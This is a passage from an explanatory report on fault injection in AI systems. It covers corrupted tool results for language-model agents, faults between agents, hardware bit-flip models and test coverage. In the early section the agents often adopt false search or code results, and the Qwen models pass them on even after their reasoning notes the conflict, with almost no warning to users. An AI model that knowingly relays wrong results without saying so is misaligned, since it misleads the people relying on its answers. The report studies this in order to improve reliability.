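Under these faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, as graded by another language model. Yet 88 to 97% of runs still finished normally, depending on the model and agent software. The most common outcome, in 56% of runs, was a finished but noticeably worse answer. A monitor that checked only for crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage.

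The 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the 20-billion-parameter version, although the uncertainty is wide enough to hide a modest difference. The software framework that runs the agent may matter more. Scores fell least for agents built with the LangChain framework, but the number of tool calls also varied between frameworks, and so did the number of faults the agents encountered.

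Agents cope much better with a tool that visibly fails than with one that returns bad data. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations on twelve types of fault. On average, they passed 92% of tests in which the tool failed to run properly but only 48% of those in which the data was poor. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), three data-analysis agents using a GPT model succeeded on 92 to 99% of tasks when tool results were correct, but their success rates fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when the results were corrupt. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents given persistently misleading results could do even worse than matched agents given no results.

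### Passing on a false result

An agent may pass on a false result because nothing in its reasoning registers the problem, or it may register the problem and pass the result on anyway. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, provide the best evidence on how often each happens. They tested 14 models with three tools and changed only the part of each result that mattered for the answer:

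- **Web search:** they replaced the answers to 418 factual questions with plausible false ones, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one.
- **Sub-agent:** a second language model supplied summaries of documents, and the researchers put a false claim in each summary.
- **Code executor:** they multiplied or divided every number the code printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

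The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the false content reached the final answer, counting only runs in which a tool returned it. It averaged 68.0% for web search, 40.1% for the sub-agent and 35.5% for the code executor. A language model judged adoption for web search and the sub-agent. It agreed with human judges on 98.5% of the 200 search answers checked.

Adopting a false answer can be reasonable. People give agents a search tool because models lack recent facts, and an agent that receives only a summary of a new paper has little basis for doubting it. Yang and colleagues therefore also calculated an override rate, the adoption rate on questions the model had answered correctly without the tool. It was 56.4% for search, 26.8% for the sub-agent and 33.5% for the code executor. For instance, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had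 no tool, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after a corrupted search. In a smaller search test, four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted about half of the false answers and had override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%.

To find out whether the models had noticed the conflict, the researchers examined the reasoning behind adopted answers. Only the two Qwen models gave their full reasoning. Multiplying their adoption rates by the share of adopted answers whose reasoning mentioned a conflict gives this breakdown:

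| Model and tool | Passed on, conflict mentioned | Passed on, no conflict mentioned | Not passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Think, search | 31.5% | 31.6% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think, search | 34.2% | 23.5% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think, code | 34.6% | 4.8% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think, code | 18.4% | 0.8% | 80.8% |

With the code executor, these models almost always detected the problem before passing on the wrong number, and in at least roughly two-thirds of these cases their reasoning contained the right number. With search, the split between detecting and missing the problem was closer to even. For two GPT models, the reasoning mentioned a conflict in fewer than 15% of adopted answers, but OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, so the models may have detected more conflicts than the summaries show. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of adopted answers from search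 and code came with a warning to the user, and most of those came from one model, Muse.

Whether a model adopts a false result can depend on how the result arrives. When six of the models received wrong code outputs from the user instead of a tool, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The models could call tools in only one of these conditions, so trust in the tool may not fully explain the drop. For search results, adoption was about the same either way. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption only modestly, from 40.2% to 30.4% for code and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search.

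### Failures between components

Some failures don't appear in any component tested alone. In the handover task, one arm can open its gripper properly and the other can close its own, but the block will still fall if the first opens too early. Such problems also occur without injection. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) describes real bugs in how parts of robot software work together. Sixteen of them gave the robot wrong information about itself or its surroundings, nine disrupted its planning, and eleven prevented it from starting its task.

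Systems of several language-model agents have many more such connections. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested teams in which a worker gathers evidence, another agent checks it and a final step produces the decision. They injected faults into the messages between agents on 100 tasks, including web administration and software engineering. Of the 15,882 runs in which the fault took effect, 80.2% failed. The criterion was strict, because some tasks required the supporting evidence to arrive as well as a correct answer. At least one run reached the right answer but failed because three pieces of evidence were missing.

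When the worker's evidence never arrived, the system always showed an immediate sign of failure. But when the message arrived with part of its content missing, 76.2% of the failures were silent, because the next agent could still read the message and carried on.

The effect also depended on where the fault occurred. In web administration tasks with the DeepSeek V4 Flash model and agents arranged in a chain, 72.2% of runs succeeded when a tool's result was lost on its way to the worker, because the worker could often look again. None succeeded when the worker's finished evidence was lost. In a second arrangement, which also sent the evidence directly to the final step, 94.4% of runs succeeded despite the same loss, but the injector could not reach the direct copy. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted every path in a follow-up test, all 18 runs failed in both arrangements.

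The ranking of faults by severity differed between tasks. With the extra path in place, altered content caused 99.6% of shopping tasks to fail but 3.1% of software-engineering tasks. Missing content caused 53.0% of shopping tasks to fail and 100% of software-engineering tasks. In shopping, the agent may already have acted successfully on the website before the fault occurs, while the software tasks need explicit evidence for the final decision.

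Each safeguard also worked mainly against particular kinds of fault. Zhou and colleagues compared two safeguards on 106 runs that had failed without protection. Resending lost messages and removing duplicates rescued 67.9% of these runs, and checking the evidence and fetching it again rescued the other 32.1%; no run was rescued by both. The first safeguard worked every time against lost and duplicated messages but did little against incomplete evidence. A campaign that injected only lost and duplicated messages would therefore have given it a perfect score and missed this weakness.

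## Does fault injection really need no formal model?

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers learned how a system fails by running it. Nobody wrote equations for how a false search result passes through a language model. The first advantage of fault injection that Morozov and colleagues list in their January 2026 review is that it doesn't require translating the system into a formal model, a mathematical description that engineers analyse in place of the system. They add that it reveals "realistic heterogeneous failure scenarios" and may be the only option for AI components, because these are often black boxes.

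### How the review reached its verdict

Morozov and colleagues searched four databases for papers from 1995 to 2023 on risk and reliability in industrial automation, and found 2,199 different papers. After several rounds of screening, they scored the remaining papers against a checklist, and 68 reached the required score. Experts suggested 24 more, for a total of 92. The abstract in the University of Luxembourg's repository instead gives 95 papers up to October 2025, so the journal version may cover three papers that the repository's full text lacks.

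The search left out papers whose abstracts contained words such as "attack", "power", "energy" or "electronic". This limited the review to industrial production, but these words are also common in research on faulty computer chips, so the search probably missed much of the work on hardware faults in neural networks. The review also predates most of the experiments on language models.

To check whether reviewers agreed on which papers to include, the team calculated a kappa statistic, which corrects for agreement by chance. If P is the share of decisions on which two reviewers agree and k is the number of options, then

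*κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)*

Their result was 0.55. With two options, include or exclude, that means agreement on about 78% of decisions. They give no agreement figure for the ratings.

The ratings cover thirteen aspects of modern production systems and range from "not advantageous" (–) through "applicable" (+) and "useful" (++) to "advantageous" (+++). The last column below shows the number of fault injection papers that the review lists for each aspect.

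| Aspect | Fault injection | Fault trees | Markov chains | Formal verification | Injection papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI components | +++ | – | – | + | 2 |
| Autonomy | +++ | – | + | ++ | 1 |
| Intelligence | +++ | – | – | ++ | 0 |
| Complex behaviour | +++ | – | + | ++ | 5 |
| Software intensity | +++ | – | ++ | ++ | 1 |
| Heterogeneity | + | ++ | ++ | + | 1 |
| Time dependencies | – | – | + | ++ | 0 |

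Only six of the 92 papers appear in the injection column. The two on AI components are BinFI, a fault injector for machine-learning programs, and a 2018 test of an open-source driving agent. For intelligence, which here means adapting behaviour to reach goals in an uncertain environment, injection got the top mark with no supporting paper. Morozov and colleagues acknowledge that they also drew on background knowledge, and that the selected papers could not fully answer their question about AI components. The top mark may well be right, but it is based more on the informed judgement of specialists, two of whom have built a fault injection tool, than on the 92 papers.

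Fault injection's mark for heterogeneity is puzzling. A heterogeneous system combines mechanical parts, electronics, networks, ordinary software and AI, so a worn joint, a late message and a flipped bit can all occur in it and interact. The reviewers praise fault injection for revealing heterogeneous failures, yet it got the lowest positive mark here, below fault trees and Markov chains, and they don't explain the difference. Perhaps the praise is for what a run can show, and the mark reflects the work of covering every kind of part. A fault tree can list a worn joint and a software bug as two events without anyone simulating them. An injection campaign needs an injector for each, and a prototype or simulator in which every part reacts properly.

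The mark for time dependencies is harder to understand. Delayed messages are among the most common injected faults, and the mistimed handover in the EAST experiments caused a safety failure in every run.

### What formal methods require of a learned component

A fault tree starts from a harmful event and works back to its causes, joining them with AND and OR gates. In *Combination of Component Fault Trees and Markov Chains*, Zeller and Montrone (2021) analyse the emergency brake of a radio-controlled car. One basic event in their tree is an ultrasonic sensor overlooking an obstacle, which they rate at one failure per 20,000 hours. Engineers can use the tree and such rates to calculate how often the whole system fails and which combinations of faults are enough to make it fail.

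If a neural network did the sensor's job, the tree would need a similar rate for the network. But how often a network misses a pedestrian depends on the light, the clothing and the street, so a single rate holds only for a particular mix of scenes. A basic fault tree also multiplies the probabilities at an AND gate, which is correct only if the inputs fail independently. If two independent sensors each miss an obstacle 1% of the time, both miss it 0.01% of the time. But two copies of one network that receive the same image will miss the same pedestrian, so the second copy adds no protection. A basic fault tree can't express this dependence.

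Fault trees also ignore the order of events, which Markov chains can represent. A Markov chain has a set of states and a rate for each move between them. In an example by Zeller and Montrone, a system moves from its initial state to a second state at a rate of 0.03, and from there to an error state at a rate of 0.02. Repair returns it to the initial state at a rate of 0.5. On average, the system takes 1/0.03 + 1/0.02, or about 83 units of time, to reach the error state and 2 units to be repaired, so it spends about 2.3% of its time in the error state.

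To use this method on a learned component, engineers have to sort its behaviour into a manageable number of states and find a rate for every move between them. The number of states also grows quickly when engineers combine components. Twenty components with two states each have more than a million joint states.

A model checker takes a finite-state model and a precise requirement, such as "the arm never moves while a person is within reach", and searches the model for any way to violate the requirement. If the search finishes without finding one, the requirement holds in every scenario the model contains, a guarantee that no injection campaign provides. The difficulty is again the model, since one small enough to check may leave out network behaviour that matters.

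### Is the network really a black box?

Morozov and colleagues call AI software a black box because the weights of a neural network have no explicit meaning. Anyone who has the weights, however, has an exact mathematical description of the network. Some verification tools work directly on this description. For an image x and a small distance ε, they try to prove that the network gives the same label to every image x′ with

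*‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε*

A proof of this kind covers more images than anyone could test, and it needs no separate formal model of the network.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the limits of formal verification tools. Some can handle only a limited number of neurons, and others can vary only a limited number of input values. Verification already struggled with ordinary programs of a few thousand lines, and modern networks have millions or billions of neurons. Specifications are often missing too. Nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like, so a tool can prove that the label stays the same but not that it is right. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that engineers should aim for statistical guarantees instead. In the development process they describe, formal verification comes last,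 after other tests have stopped finding errors.

The review itself includes a method that represents a robot's learned controller as a Markov chain and checks it with a probabilistic model checker. Calling fault injection "potentially the only option" is therefore too strong for small networks and simple controllers, though it is much closer to true for large language models. Proofs about altered images assume that the hardware works, so they don't show what happens when a weight changes in memory.

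Morozov and colleagues give another reason for preferring injection. Engineers who test ordinary software can check extreme cases and extrapolate to the cases between them, but AI software may behave erratically in those intermediate cases. This objection to conventional testing is fair, but it applies equally to injection. If a network's behaviour can change abruptly between two similar inputs, it can also do so between two similar faults, and an injection campaign tries only some of the possible faults.

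Fault injection can also be used with formal models. COMPASS, a set of tools the review covers, combines fault injection with formal verification and produces fault trees.

### What a campaign still has to assume

Morozov and colleagues acknowledge that fault injection requires "at least a detailed executable model of the system", so engineers can often draw a fault tree long before they can inject a fault. For a robot, the executable model is usually a simulator built from equations for movement, friction and contact. The simulator is also a mathematical model, often far larger than a fault tree, but engineers run it instead of analysing it by hand. Gaps in the simulator can weaken a test, as its short memory did in Joy's robot-arm experiment.

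The workload and the failure criterion are also simplifications. A drive in which one car cuts in represents all driving, and a changed word in a chatbot's answer may or may not count as a failure, depending on the criterion.

The fault model is usually the weakest of these assumptions. *ReaLM* (2025), a study of errors in language models, uses random bit flips and describes them as an abstraction. It leaves out memory faults because error-correcting codes can handle them, and permanent faults because they are relatively easy to detect. The second reason is doubtful, since Ma and colleagues trained models on machines with lasting defects and usually saw nothing unusual in the results. Morozov and colleagues write that injected faults must be realistic and that examples of real faults are hard to find. They suggest that generative AI could produce realistic faults, but these would still need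 checking against real ones.

### How closely do software faults resemble hardware faults?

Researchers can imitate a hardware fault at several levels. At the application level, they change weights or activations, and at the instruction level, they change the registers a GPU's instructions use. Below that, they simulate the chip's circuits, either at register-transfer level, which describes how data moves between registers, or gate by gate. They can also put a real chip in a beam of radiation.

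Circuit simulation is very slow. *Thales* (2022) injected every possible single bit flip into the registers of a simulated chip while it computed one small network layer, which took 2.629 billion injections and 216,000 processor-hours. The results closely matched its formulas for estimating vulnerability, so for that chip a mathematical model could replace much of the injection. Altenbernd and colleagues ruled out circuit simulation for their training experiments because it takes too much computing time, and application-level faults because they don't spread realistically. They compromised by injecting faults at the instruction level, which they acknowledged doesn't fully reproduce real intermittent faults.

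In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues exposed GPUs to neutron beams hundreds of millions of times stronger than the natural radiation at sea level. The GPUs ran object detectors and, separately, large matrix multiplications. One neutron often corrupted several numbers in the result of a multiplication, sometimes a whole block, whereas flipping one bit in software always corrupted exactly one number.

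They then tried more drastic faults in software, such as replacing a value with a random one, or doing so in all 32 threads that a GPU runs together. On the object detector YOLOv3, a mixture of these faults and single flips produced about the same percentage of critical errors as the beam did, where a critical error is one that changed what the network detected. That percentage was 3.53 times as high as with single flips alone for 16-bit numbers, and 8.66 times as high for 32-bit numbers.

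The close match with the beam is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers injected faults only on images that had already led to critical errors in the beam. The comparison between single flips and the mixture does not have this problem, since both used the same images.

**Circuit simulation.** Other researchers found an error in the opposite direction. Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *ENFOR-SA*, injected nearly 42 million faults into ten image classifiers that use 8-bit integers. They injected some in software and others in a simulated systolic array, a grid of small circuits that multiply and add. The percentages are the share of faults that changed the network's chosen label:

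| Network | Faults in software | Faults in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% |
| DeiT-T | 9.95% | 0.91% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% |
| ResNet50 | 0.97% | 0.34% |
| Mean of all ten | 2.98% | 0.55% |

On average, injecting faults in software made the networks look more than five times as vulnerable as they were in the circuit simulation. It also ranked DeiT-T as the most vulnerable, whereas in the circuit simulation DeiT-T came second to MobileNetV2. To save time, Tonetto and colleagues simulated only the grid in circuit detail, so their figures leave out faults in the chip's memory and central control.

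The two results are compatible because injecting faults in software can distort the outcome in opposite directions. Software injection starts with an error that has already reached the program, so it skips the faults that the hardware would have masked, for example when a corrupted weight is multiplied by an activation of zero. This makes the network look more fragile than it is. But software injection may also change one number where a real fault would change many, which makes the network look more robust than it is. Which effect is larger depends on the chip, the number format and the network, so no single correction factor can fix the results.

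A wrong overall failure rate would matter less if software injection still showed which safeguard works best. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, tested this with three image classifiers and three safeguards that all limit activation values. They injected permanent faults at the instruction level and compared the results with those from changing weights and activations.

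The ranking of the safeguards changed completely between application-level and instruction-level injection. For the classifier ResNet18, the safeguards seemed to make little difference in the application-level tests, but two of them increased the share of faults that led to a wrong label in the instruction-level tests. No application-level fault caused a crash, whereas up to 47.5% of instruction-level faults did. The application-level campaign took about 3 hours and the instruction-level campaign about 96, although they ran on different computers. Someone who relies on the quicker tests to pick a safeguard could therefore choose one that makes the system worse.

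The most detailed evidence on lasting GPU defects comes from *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of whom work at the chipmaker Nvidia, simulated one of the company's data-centre GPUs gate by gate for more than three million simulator-hours. They held single points in the circuits permanently at 0 or 1 and examined about 25,000 cases in which the output was wrong but no error was reported.

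About half of the corrupted values had become zero. Another 48% had bits flipped but were still ordinary numbers. Fewer than 40% of these had exactly one bit changed. Only 1.01% of the corrupted values were infinite or "not a number", so software that checks only for such values would miss nearly all of the corruption.

Flips were also rarer in the higher bits of each number, and the exponent bits were the least affected. Most software injectors choose bits uniformly, so for this kind of defect they flip the most harmful bits too often and miss the zeros and the values with many wrong bits. The zeros may partly be a product of the experiment, because the output memory initially contained zeros and some faults stopped the GPU from writing to it. In a real program, the same memory might hold old data.

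Even this simulation rests on a fault model. Tung and colleagues modeled defects as points stuck at 0 or 1 because commercial tools generally don't support more accurate models, and they reduced the GPU to two of its processing units. They argue that other defects would spread along the same paths and leave similar patterns, but they did not test this.

Results from one kind of chip may not apply to another either. Tung and colleagues contrast their findings with reports from ordinary processors, where 72 to 98% of bit-flip errors involved a single bit. Even radiation tests have this limit. According to *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022), a processor built on a reprogrammable prototype chip shows different faults and error rates from the same design made as a finished chip.

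### What is avoided and what is only moved

Morozov and colleagues are right that fault injection avoids one difficult piece of modelling. Once a fault is in the system, engineers don't have to describe how the error spreads, because they can watch it spread in the running system. Fault trees and Markov chains require them to work this out in advance, which is hardest for a neural network.

The benefit begins only at the point of injection, though. The fault model has to cover everything before that, from the physical defect to the first wrong value. Engineers can assume less by injecting faults at a lower level, but each run then takes longer.

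*LLM-PRISM* combines circuit-level simulation with fault injection in software, because simulating the training of a language model entirely at circuit level would take far too long. The researchers simulated parts of an Nvidia H100 GPU, recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output, and reproduced these patterns in software during 7,664 training runs. They used the simulation to choose which bits to corrupt, but had to reason out where and when the errors would appear during training. They also assumed that only one defect was present at a time. This fault model is much better grounded than random bit flips, but it took a large modelling effort to build.

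The claim that fault injection needs no formal model holds best for software agents. When an injector replaces a search result with a false one, the agent receives the same kind of text that a faulty tool could return, so the injector does not need to imitate hardware. The tester still has to choose which false results to inject and in what proportions. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on reports from real projects, but used it only as a stress test.

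## Why can no campaign cover every fault?

No campaign can cover every fault because the fault space is usually far too large to search, and the list of fault types that defines it is incomplete. Faster computers help only with the first problem. Morozov and colleagues consider it obviously impossible to identify every failure scenario, and advise engineers to focus on the most hazardous and most probable ones.

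### The size of the fault space

Take an image classifier with 25 million weights, roughly the size of ResNet50, and store each weight as a 32-bit number. The simplest fault model, one flipped bit in one weight, already allows

*25,000,000 × 32 = 800,000,000 faults*

Whether a flip changes the label depends on the image, so engineers would have to try each fault on every test image. With 50,000 images, that makes 4 × 10^13 runs, which would take about 1,270 years at 1,000 runs a second.

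Testing two flips at once would take far longer, because there are about 3.2 × 10^17 possible pairs of bits. Trying each pair on a single image would take the same computer some 10 million years. If both flips have to hit the same weight, as in the experiments by Sun, Coalson and colleagues, the number of pairs falls to 12.4 billion, so a small change in the fault model can affect testing time more than a faster computer would.

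Researchers who estimated how long exhaustive testing would take for the systems they studied got smaller but still impractical figures. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) flipped every bit of every weight in eight small networks that recognise handwritten digits. It estimated that the same analysis of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, would take about 942 days. DriveFI's developers estimated that an exhaustive search of the faults they considered in self-driving systems would take 615 days.

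Weights are easier to cover than activations because they stay the same from one input to the next. A language model that writes 1,000 tokens computes new activations for each one, and a fault can occur during any of those computations. A campaign cannot test every input either, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts of just 20 tokens.

For robots and vehicles, several dimensions of the fault space are continuous:

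| Dimension | Example | Can engineers list every value? |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Bit 30 of one particular weight | Yes, but the list may be very long |
| Start and duration | A sensor sticks after 12.37 seconds, for 0.8 seconds | No, time is continuous |
| Parameter value | The sensor sticks at 83.2 km/h | No, speed is continuous |
| Operating context | Distance to the next car, light, road friction | No, and there are many such conditions |
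| Fault type | Stuck value, delay, flipped bit | Only the types someone has thought of |

A speed stored as a 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion values, so engineers test only a grid of them. For the cruise controller with the stuck velocity sensor, they could try every whole number from 0 to 200 km/h and 600 starting times in a one-minute drive, for a total of 120,600 runs. If the sensor can also recover at any of those time steps, the total rises to about 36 million. Ten settings each for the other car's speed, the gap between the cars and the road friction bring it to 36 billion, for one type of fault in one sensor. A dangerous combination may still lie between the grid points.

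### Grouping faults and trying them all

Engineers can reduce the number of runs by finding faults that must have the same effect. Suppose a processor writes a number to a register and first reads it a thousand clock cycles later. A flip of a given bit has the same effect at any moment in between, so one run can cover all thousand cycles. If the program overwrites the number without reading it, the flip has no effect and needs no run. A flip can also have no effect because of ReLU, an activation function in many networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. If a flip turns −0.5 into −0.75 just before a ReLU, the output is zero either way.

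Faults with the same effect form an equivalence class. These classes rarely shrink the fault space enough, so researchers also group faults with similar effects. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) sorts the values in each layer into intervals within which flipping a given bit changes the number by a similar amount. For example, flipping bit 30 makes a number just below 1 enormous and a number just above 2 almost zero, so the two belong in different intervals. The method needed at most about 15 intervals for each combination of layer and bit. It then injects faults into some values from each interval and weights the results by how common such values are.

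They checked this approach on ResNet8, a classifier small enough to test all 9.4 million single-bit activation faults on 5,000 images. The grouped method needed 34,934 injections, and its estimated failure rates were within one percentage point of the true ones. The largest network they studied, DeiT-Base, has 232 million such faults, too many for the same check.

The intervals group faults only by how far they move a number. Equally large errors can do different amounts of damage at different places in a layer, so one injection per interval is not enough. This grouping is also better for estimating an average than for finding a rare, dangerous fault, which may share an interval with thousands of harmless ones.

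A campaign can cover its whole fault model if the system is small, like ResNet8, or the fault model is narrow. *SpikeFI* (2024) describes an injector for spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. Its function for "complete" campaigns injects one fault into each element of a chosen layer. In the example given, each fault flips the top bit of one of the layer's 8-bit weights. That campaign covers every fault in its fault model, but leaves out the other seven bits, every other layer and all combinations of faults.

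A proof can sometimes replace fault-injection runs. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a tool for networks that store their weights at low precision. The tool represents the possible flips as symbols, calculates which results they could lead to, and either proves that no harmful flip exists or identifies all the vulnerable weights. It is meant for deliberate attacks, but a proof that no flip of a certain kind does harm also covers accidental flips of that kind. The proof doesn't cover faults outside the stored weights, such as a camera image that arrives late.

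### Can results extend to faults nobody tried?

Morozov and colleagues argue that safe results at two fault values don't show that AI software is safe at the values between them, because the software "cannot guarantee continuity". For example, a car might stay safe when its speed sensor sticks at 80 km/h and at 82 km/h, but not at 81 km/h.

Taken literally, this is wrong for many networks. A function is continuous if we can keep the change in its output as small as we like by making the change in its input small enough. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that every ReLU network is continuous because it computes a function made of linear pieces that join at their edges.

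Continuity alone is of little use to a tester, though, because it doesn't limit how fast the output can change. The Lipschitz constant does. It is the smallest number L for which

*‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − y‖*

holds for all inputs x and y. Let f be the lead of the winning label over its closest rival, and suppose the lead is 2 for a tested image. The label then can't change for any image within a distance of 2/L. If L is 10, the test covers everything within 0.2 of the tested image. If L is a million, it covers almost nothing.

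*Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* (2026) points out that every network with a Lipschitz activation function has a Lipschitz constant L, but that finding it is difficult. This holds for networks built from weighted sums and such activation functions. Standard attention also multiplies activations by one another, so it is continuous but has no single L for all inputs. The simplest method multiplies the constants of the individual layers, which gives an upper bound that can be quite conservative, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about a million, even if the network's actual constant is far smaller.

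Calculating the exact constant is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for all large networks. For ReLU networks with three layers, even approximating it within any fixed factor is NP-hard, as *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove that the exact problem stays hard even for a restricted class of networks with a single hidden layer. These results concern the worst case, and useful bounds for particular networks are still possible. The algorithm in *ExLipBaB* (2026) can stop at any time and still give guaranteed upper and lower bounds.

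Even with a good bound, the number of tests needed grows rapidly with the number of parameters. If each test covers a step of 0.1 along a scale from 0 to 1, two parameters need about 100 tests and ten need 10 billion. An image has many thousands of values. A bound could help with the stuck velocity sensor, which has only two parameters, but it would have to account for the whole car and the surrounding traffic as well as the controller.

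Bit flips are a further problem because a single flip can change a weight by a large amount. Although a ReLU network's output is continuous in each weight, one flip may barely change a weight while another makes it enormous, so testers can't infer anything about the second flip from a harmless result for the first.

Decisions can also change abruptly when the numbers behind them change smoothly. A classifier's label switches as soon as a second score overtakes the first, and a robot that releases a block a fraction of a second too early drops it. Mixture-of-experts models have such abrupt changes inside them, because a tiny change can alter which parts of the model they select.

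Ordinary software can also change its behaviour abruptly. A program that brakes when the gap falls below 30 metres will brake at 29.9 metres but not at 30.1. An engineer can read that threshold in the code and test both sides of it, but nobody can locate a large network's boundaries this way. Morozov and colleagues are therefore right to warn against extrapolation, but the reason is that the boundaries are unknown, not discontinuity, since many of the networks they have in mind are continuous.

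### Faults missing from the list

A campaign that tried every fault in its fault model would still miss the types that nobody had put into the model, and more computing time would not reveal them. In their 2024 survey, Yu and colleagues compared failures that had occurred in AI systems with the faults that existing tools could inject. They list no tool for 21 of the 57 types in their comparison.

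| Layer | Types compared | Types without a tool | Examples without a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 9 | 2 | Defective code, wrong configuration |
| Model | 10 | 0 | |
| Framework | 6 | 4 | Misused programming interfaces, poor performance |
| Toolkit | 11 | 5 | Faults in NCCL and NVLink, the software and hardware that connect GPUs |
| Platform | 11 | 6 | Memory leaks, programs competing for a GPU |
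| Infrastructure | 10 | 4 | GPU out of memory, GPU disconnected from its host |

The proportion of 21 in 57 depends on how finely the researchers divided the types, and some types are far more common than others, so it doesn't measure the share of real failures that testers miss. In one study they cite, 65% of the failures specific to deep learning came from GPUs running out of memory, which is one of the types without a tool.

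Newer injectors cover some faults that earlier ones missed. Injectors for software agents return false tool results and alter messages between agents, and *LLM-PRISM* reproduces the effects of permanent GPU defects. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) tests seven fault modes, including bursts and structured patterns, but all seven consist of corrupted bits. None of these tools causes a memory leak or makes programs compete for a GPU.

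Faults can also occur together. Yu and colleagues note that most tools inject a fault at only one layer, whereas real distributed systems sometimes have several faults at once. The 57 types alone can form 1,596 different pairs, not counting variations in the location and time of each fault.

### Three meanings of coverage

Engineers use the word "coverage" for several quantities, and a campaign can score high on one and low on another. Suppose a fault model allows a million faults in a network with 50 layers. Engineers inject 10,000 of them, spread over 45 layers, and a safeguard handles 9,900 of the injected faults.

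| Measure | What it describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-space coverage | The share of possible faults that the campaign has tried or can speak for | 1%, counting only faults tried |
| Fault-tolerance coverage | The probability that the safeguard handles a fault, given that the fault occurs | Estimated at 99% |
| Structural coverage | The share of the system's parts that the campaign has exercised | 90% of layers |

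Grouping can raise the first figure, because one run may represent many equivalent faults. The second is a fair estimate only if the injected faults resemble those that occur in practice. The third depends on what counts as a part. *DeepGauge* (2018) proposes measures of structural coverage for testing neural networks without injected faults. One measure divides the normal range of each neuron's output into k sections and calculates the share of sections the tests reach. The paper uses k = 1,000 and k = 10,000. With finer sections, the same tests on the same network can only score the same or lower.

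### What a perfect structural score guarantees

Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure*, applied structural coverage to fault injection in data centres. They studied servers that detect and repair their own faults through four layers: the hardware, the firmware that monitors it, the management software that diagnoses problems, and the orchestration software that takes servers out of service and restores them. They drew a graph with components as nodes and with edges for the paths along which faults can spread. Coverage is then

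*C = (edges exercised) / (all edges in the graph)*

For Alpha, a platform in use for four years, they took the edges from 72,550 repair tickets, connecting two components if they appeared together in at least 50 tickets. For Beta and Gamma, which were still in development, they relied mainly on design documents.

The existing test plans for the three platforms contained 233, 459 and 384 tests but covered only 20 to 25% of the edges. None of the tests followed a fault from layer to layer, although 49% of Alpha's tickets involved more than one layer. Tickets that spanned all four layers took an average of 36.5 days to resolve, compared with 5.5 days for tickets that involved only one.

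Kulkarni and colleagues' adaptive planner scores each possible test by how often such faults have occurred, how many components they could reach and how many untested edges the test would cover. It picks the test with the highest score, updates the coverage and repeats. In simulation, it reached 100% coverage after 10 tests on Alpha, 12 on Beta and 9 on Gamma. Picking tests at random from the same pool also reached 100%, typically after 14 tests on Beta and 11 on Gamma. Most of the improvement therefore came from testing across layers at all, as the researchers acknowledge.

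The low scores of the old plans are more informative than the perfect scores because they point to particular paths that nobody had tested. In the simulation, an edge on Alpha counted as exercised if the repair tickets contained evidence of a fault spreading that way. The edges had come from those same tickets, so full coverage was almost inevitable once the planner's tests reached every edge, even though no faults were injected. The score also left out 25 edges that represent intended paths in Alpha's design. If the tests exercised none of these, coverage of all 59 edges would be 58%. And the campaign with the perfect score did not test how the firmware behaves.

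Missing knowledge can even improve the score, because an undiscovered path is left out of the total and so cannot lower the percentage. Gamma's graph has as many nodes as Beta's but only 20 edges to Beta's 29. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the difference to Gamma's early stage of development, which limited how many paths they could identify.

The researchers also ran four of Gamma's nine tests on real hardware. All four confirmed the predicted paths, but three revealed weaknesses missing from the graph. When they injected a leak and an overheating GPU together, the software recommended two separate repairs, although a single cooling failure could explain both. When they lowered a temperature threshold in a controller, the management software accepted the resulting false alarm without comparing it with the real temperature. These paths count as covered because the fault spread along them,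 whether or not the safeguard responded well.

In the remaining case, a simulated circuit-board fault made sensors disappear from the readings. The health checker examined only sensors that still provided data, so it raised no alarm. In its list of fault types, the team had assumed that a signal exists but fails to get through, and it now suggests adding a type for signals that vanish.

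## What can a random sample of faults establish?

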